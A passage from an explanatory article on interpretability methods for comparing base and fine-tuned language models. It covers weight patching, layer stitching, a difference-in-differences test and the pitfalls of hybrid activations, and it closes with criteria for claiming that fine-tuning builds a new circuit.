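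On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating the middle heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and pass it on.

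A head can therefore enter a circuit after fine-tuning because it receives a new signal, even if its own weights have hardly changed. This could be true of the heads that Park and colleagues call emergent, and weight patching could test it.

Weight patching copies one component at a time, so it misses weights that work only together, and Sun and colleagues found that the early neurons do act collectively. The exact test is also slow, taking about 25 hours to cover every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model. A gradient approximation took six seconds and found 80% of the same top neurons in that model, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model.

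### Stitching two checkpoints together

Layer stitching joins the first few layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other. The researcher moves the junction up or down to see where the behaviour changes. Like cross-model activation patching, this needs compatible representations in both checkpoints.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used it to study how well models tell human-written from AI-written German texts. The score is d′, which is 0 for guessing and negative if a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. For summaries of textbook chapters, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers:

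| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The early layers seem to decide the outcome, but some of these effects must come from combining the two models. The last hybrid did far worse than either parent, and a hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73, better than either. Laubrock tested the same stitches on a factual judgement that fine-tuning had barely changed, and the hybrids stayed close to their parents. Laubrock notes that this control is imperfect because the models were good at the factual judgement, so a small disturbance is less likely to reorder their answers.

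Laubrock also warns that the early weights can carry the difference into another network even if the model computes it elsewhere. Activation patching at layer 16 supports this: swapping activations at the text's tokens changed nothing, while swapping those at the question after the text transferred the whole difference. The early weights had changed, but by the middle of the network their effect was in how the model processed the question.

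### Do the new late layers need the new early ones?

Suppose fine-tuning changed the late layers of a model and patching shows that they matter. They might work on the base model's earlier computation, or they might depend on changes below them. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these possibilities with a difference-in-differences test:

1. Let the base and tuned models continue the same prompt until they choose different next tokens.
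2. Split both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way up, and run all four combinations of earlier and late layers.
3. In each run, record the margin Y, which is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token.
4. Compute how much the tuned late layers raise the margin after each kind of earlier computation.

With the earlier layers written first,

Δ_base = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

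Δ_tuned = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

C = Δ_tuned − Δ_base

If C is near zero, the late layers work about as well on the base model's state as on their own. If C is positive, they depend on earlier changes.

| Model | Effect on the base state | Effect on their own state | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | 3.43 | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.76 | 2.44 | 1.68 |

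OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers had a large effect even on activations from a model without that training, so the base model already produced the inputs they use. This is good evidence that OpenMath2 reuses the earlier computation, but its late layers could still contain either a strengthened version of an existing mechanism or a new one.

A positive C isn't enough to identify a new circuit either. Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction, and the other received it as an invented code. C was higher with the code in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The base model may have already understood the instruction, while the earlier layers had to learn what the code meant. Learning the code could involve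 new stored content, a new connection or both.

The test also measures a single token at a point where the models disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was only 56% as large.

### Unnatural states and dormant pathways

All these hybrids can contain activations that neither model would produce on a real input. If a tuned component fails in the base model, the base model may lack the steps that would use its output, or combining the two models may have disturbed the network. Mistaking disturbance for missing steps favours the view that fine-tuning builds new circuits, because a function the base model already has seems to be absent.

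Patching can also activate a dormant pathway, a route that exists in the weights but that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the shop's base model has a very weak link from detecting anger to apologising. A strong patched signal could trigger an apology through this link, even though the fine-tuned assistant apologises by another route. This error biases the result towards reuse. Injected vectors that are much stronger than the model's own signals, such as the one that made Gemma follow the ABA pattern, might also work by activating dormant pathways.

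Several checks reduce these risks. Zhou patched each model's own state back into it and recovered the original output exactly, which rules out errors in the patching procedure. Laubrock checked that the stitched models still predicted ordinary text well. Researchers can also keep patched activations within their normal range and compare each patch with a random one of the same size.

### What a claim of a new circuit should include

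A list of components that matter only after fine-tuning isn't enough. A convincing claim would include:

1. The same search on both models, with the same prompts, size limit and score.
2. A repeated search of the unchanged base model, and a search on an unrelated task, to show how much circuits differ anyway.
3. A test that ablating the proposed circuit breaks the new behaviour in the fine-tuned model.
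4. A stated function for each important component, and an intervention that changes the answer as that function predicts.
5. A search for the same function in the base model on other inputs.

The search on other inputs is the easiest to neglect. In the study of cue-following, searching only chat prompts would have made it look as if fine-tuning had created a behaviour that the base models already showed in plain text.

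Suppose the shop trains its assistant to compute the last digit of a return code by adding the other digits and keeping the units digit of the sum. The base model has never seen these codes, but it may add digits in ordinary sums. The researcher could run the base model on "4 + 9 =", save the activation that seems to hold the 3, and patch it into the tuned model where that model computes the last digit. If the code then ends in 3, the tuned model can use a quantity that the base model already computed, which is evidence against fine-tuning having built a new way of adding. If the patch has no effect, the researcher should try other layers, tokens and phrasings, and try adding examples to the prompt.

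The claim should also list which inputs the researchers searched, since no search of an ordinary language model can cover them all. Compiled models such as the letter counter avoid this problem.
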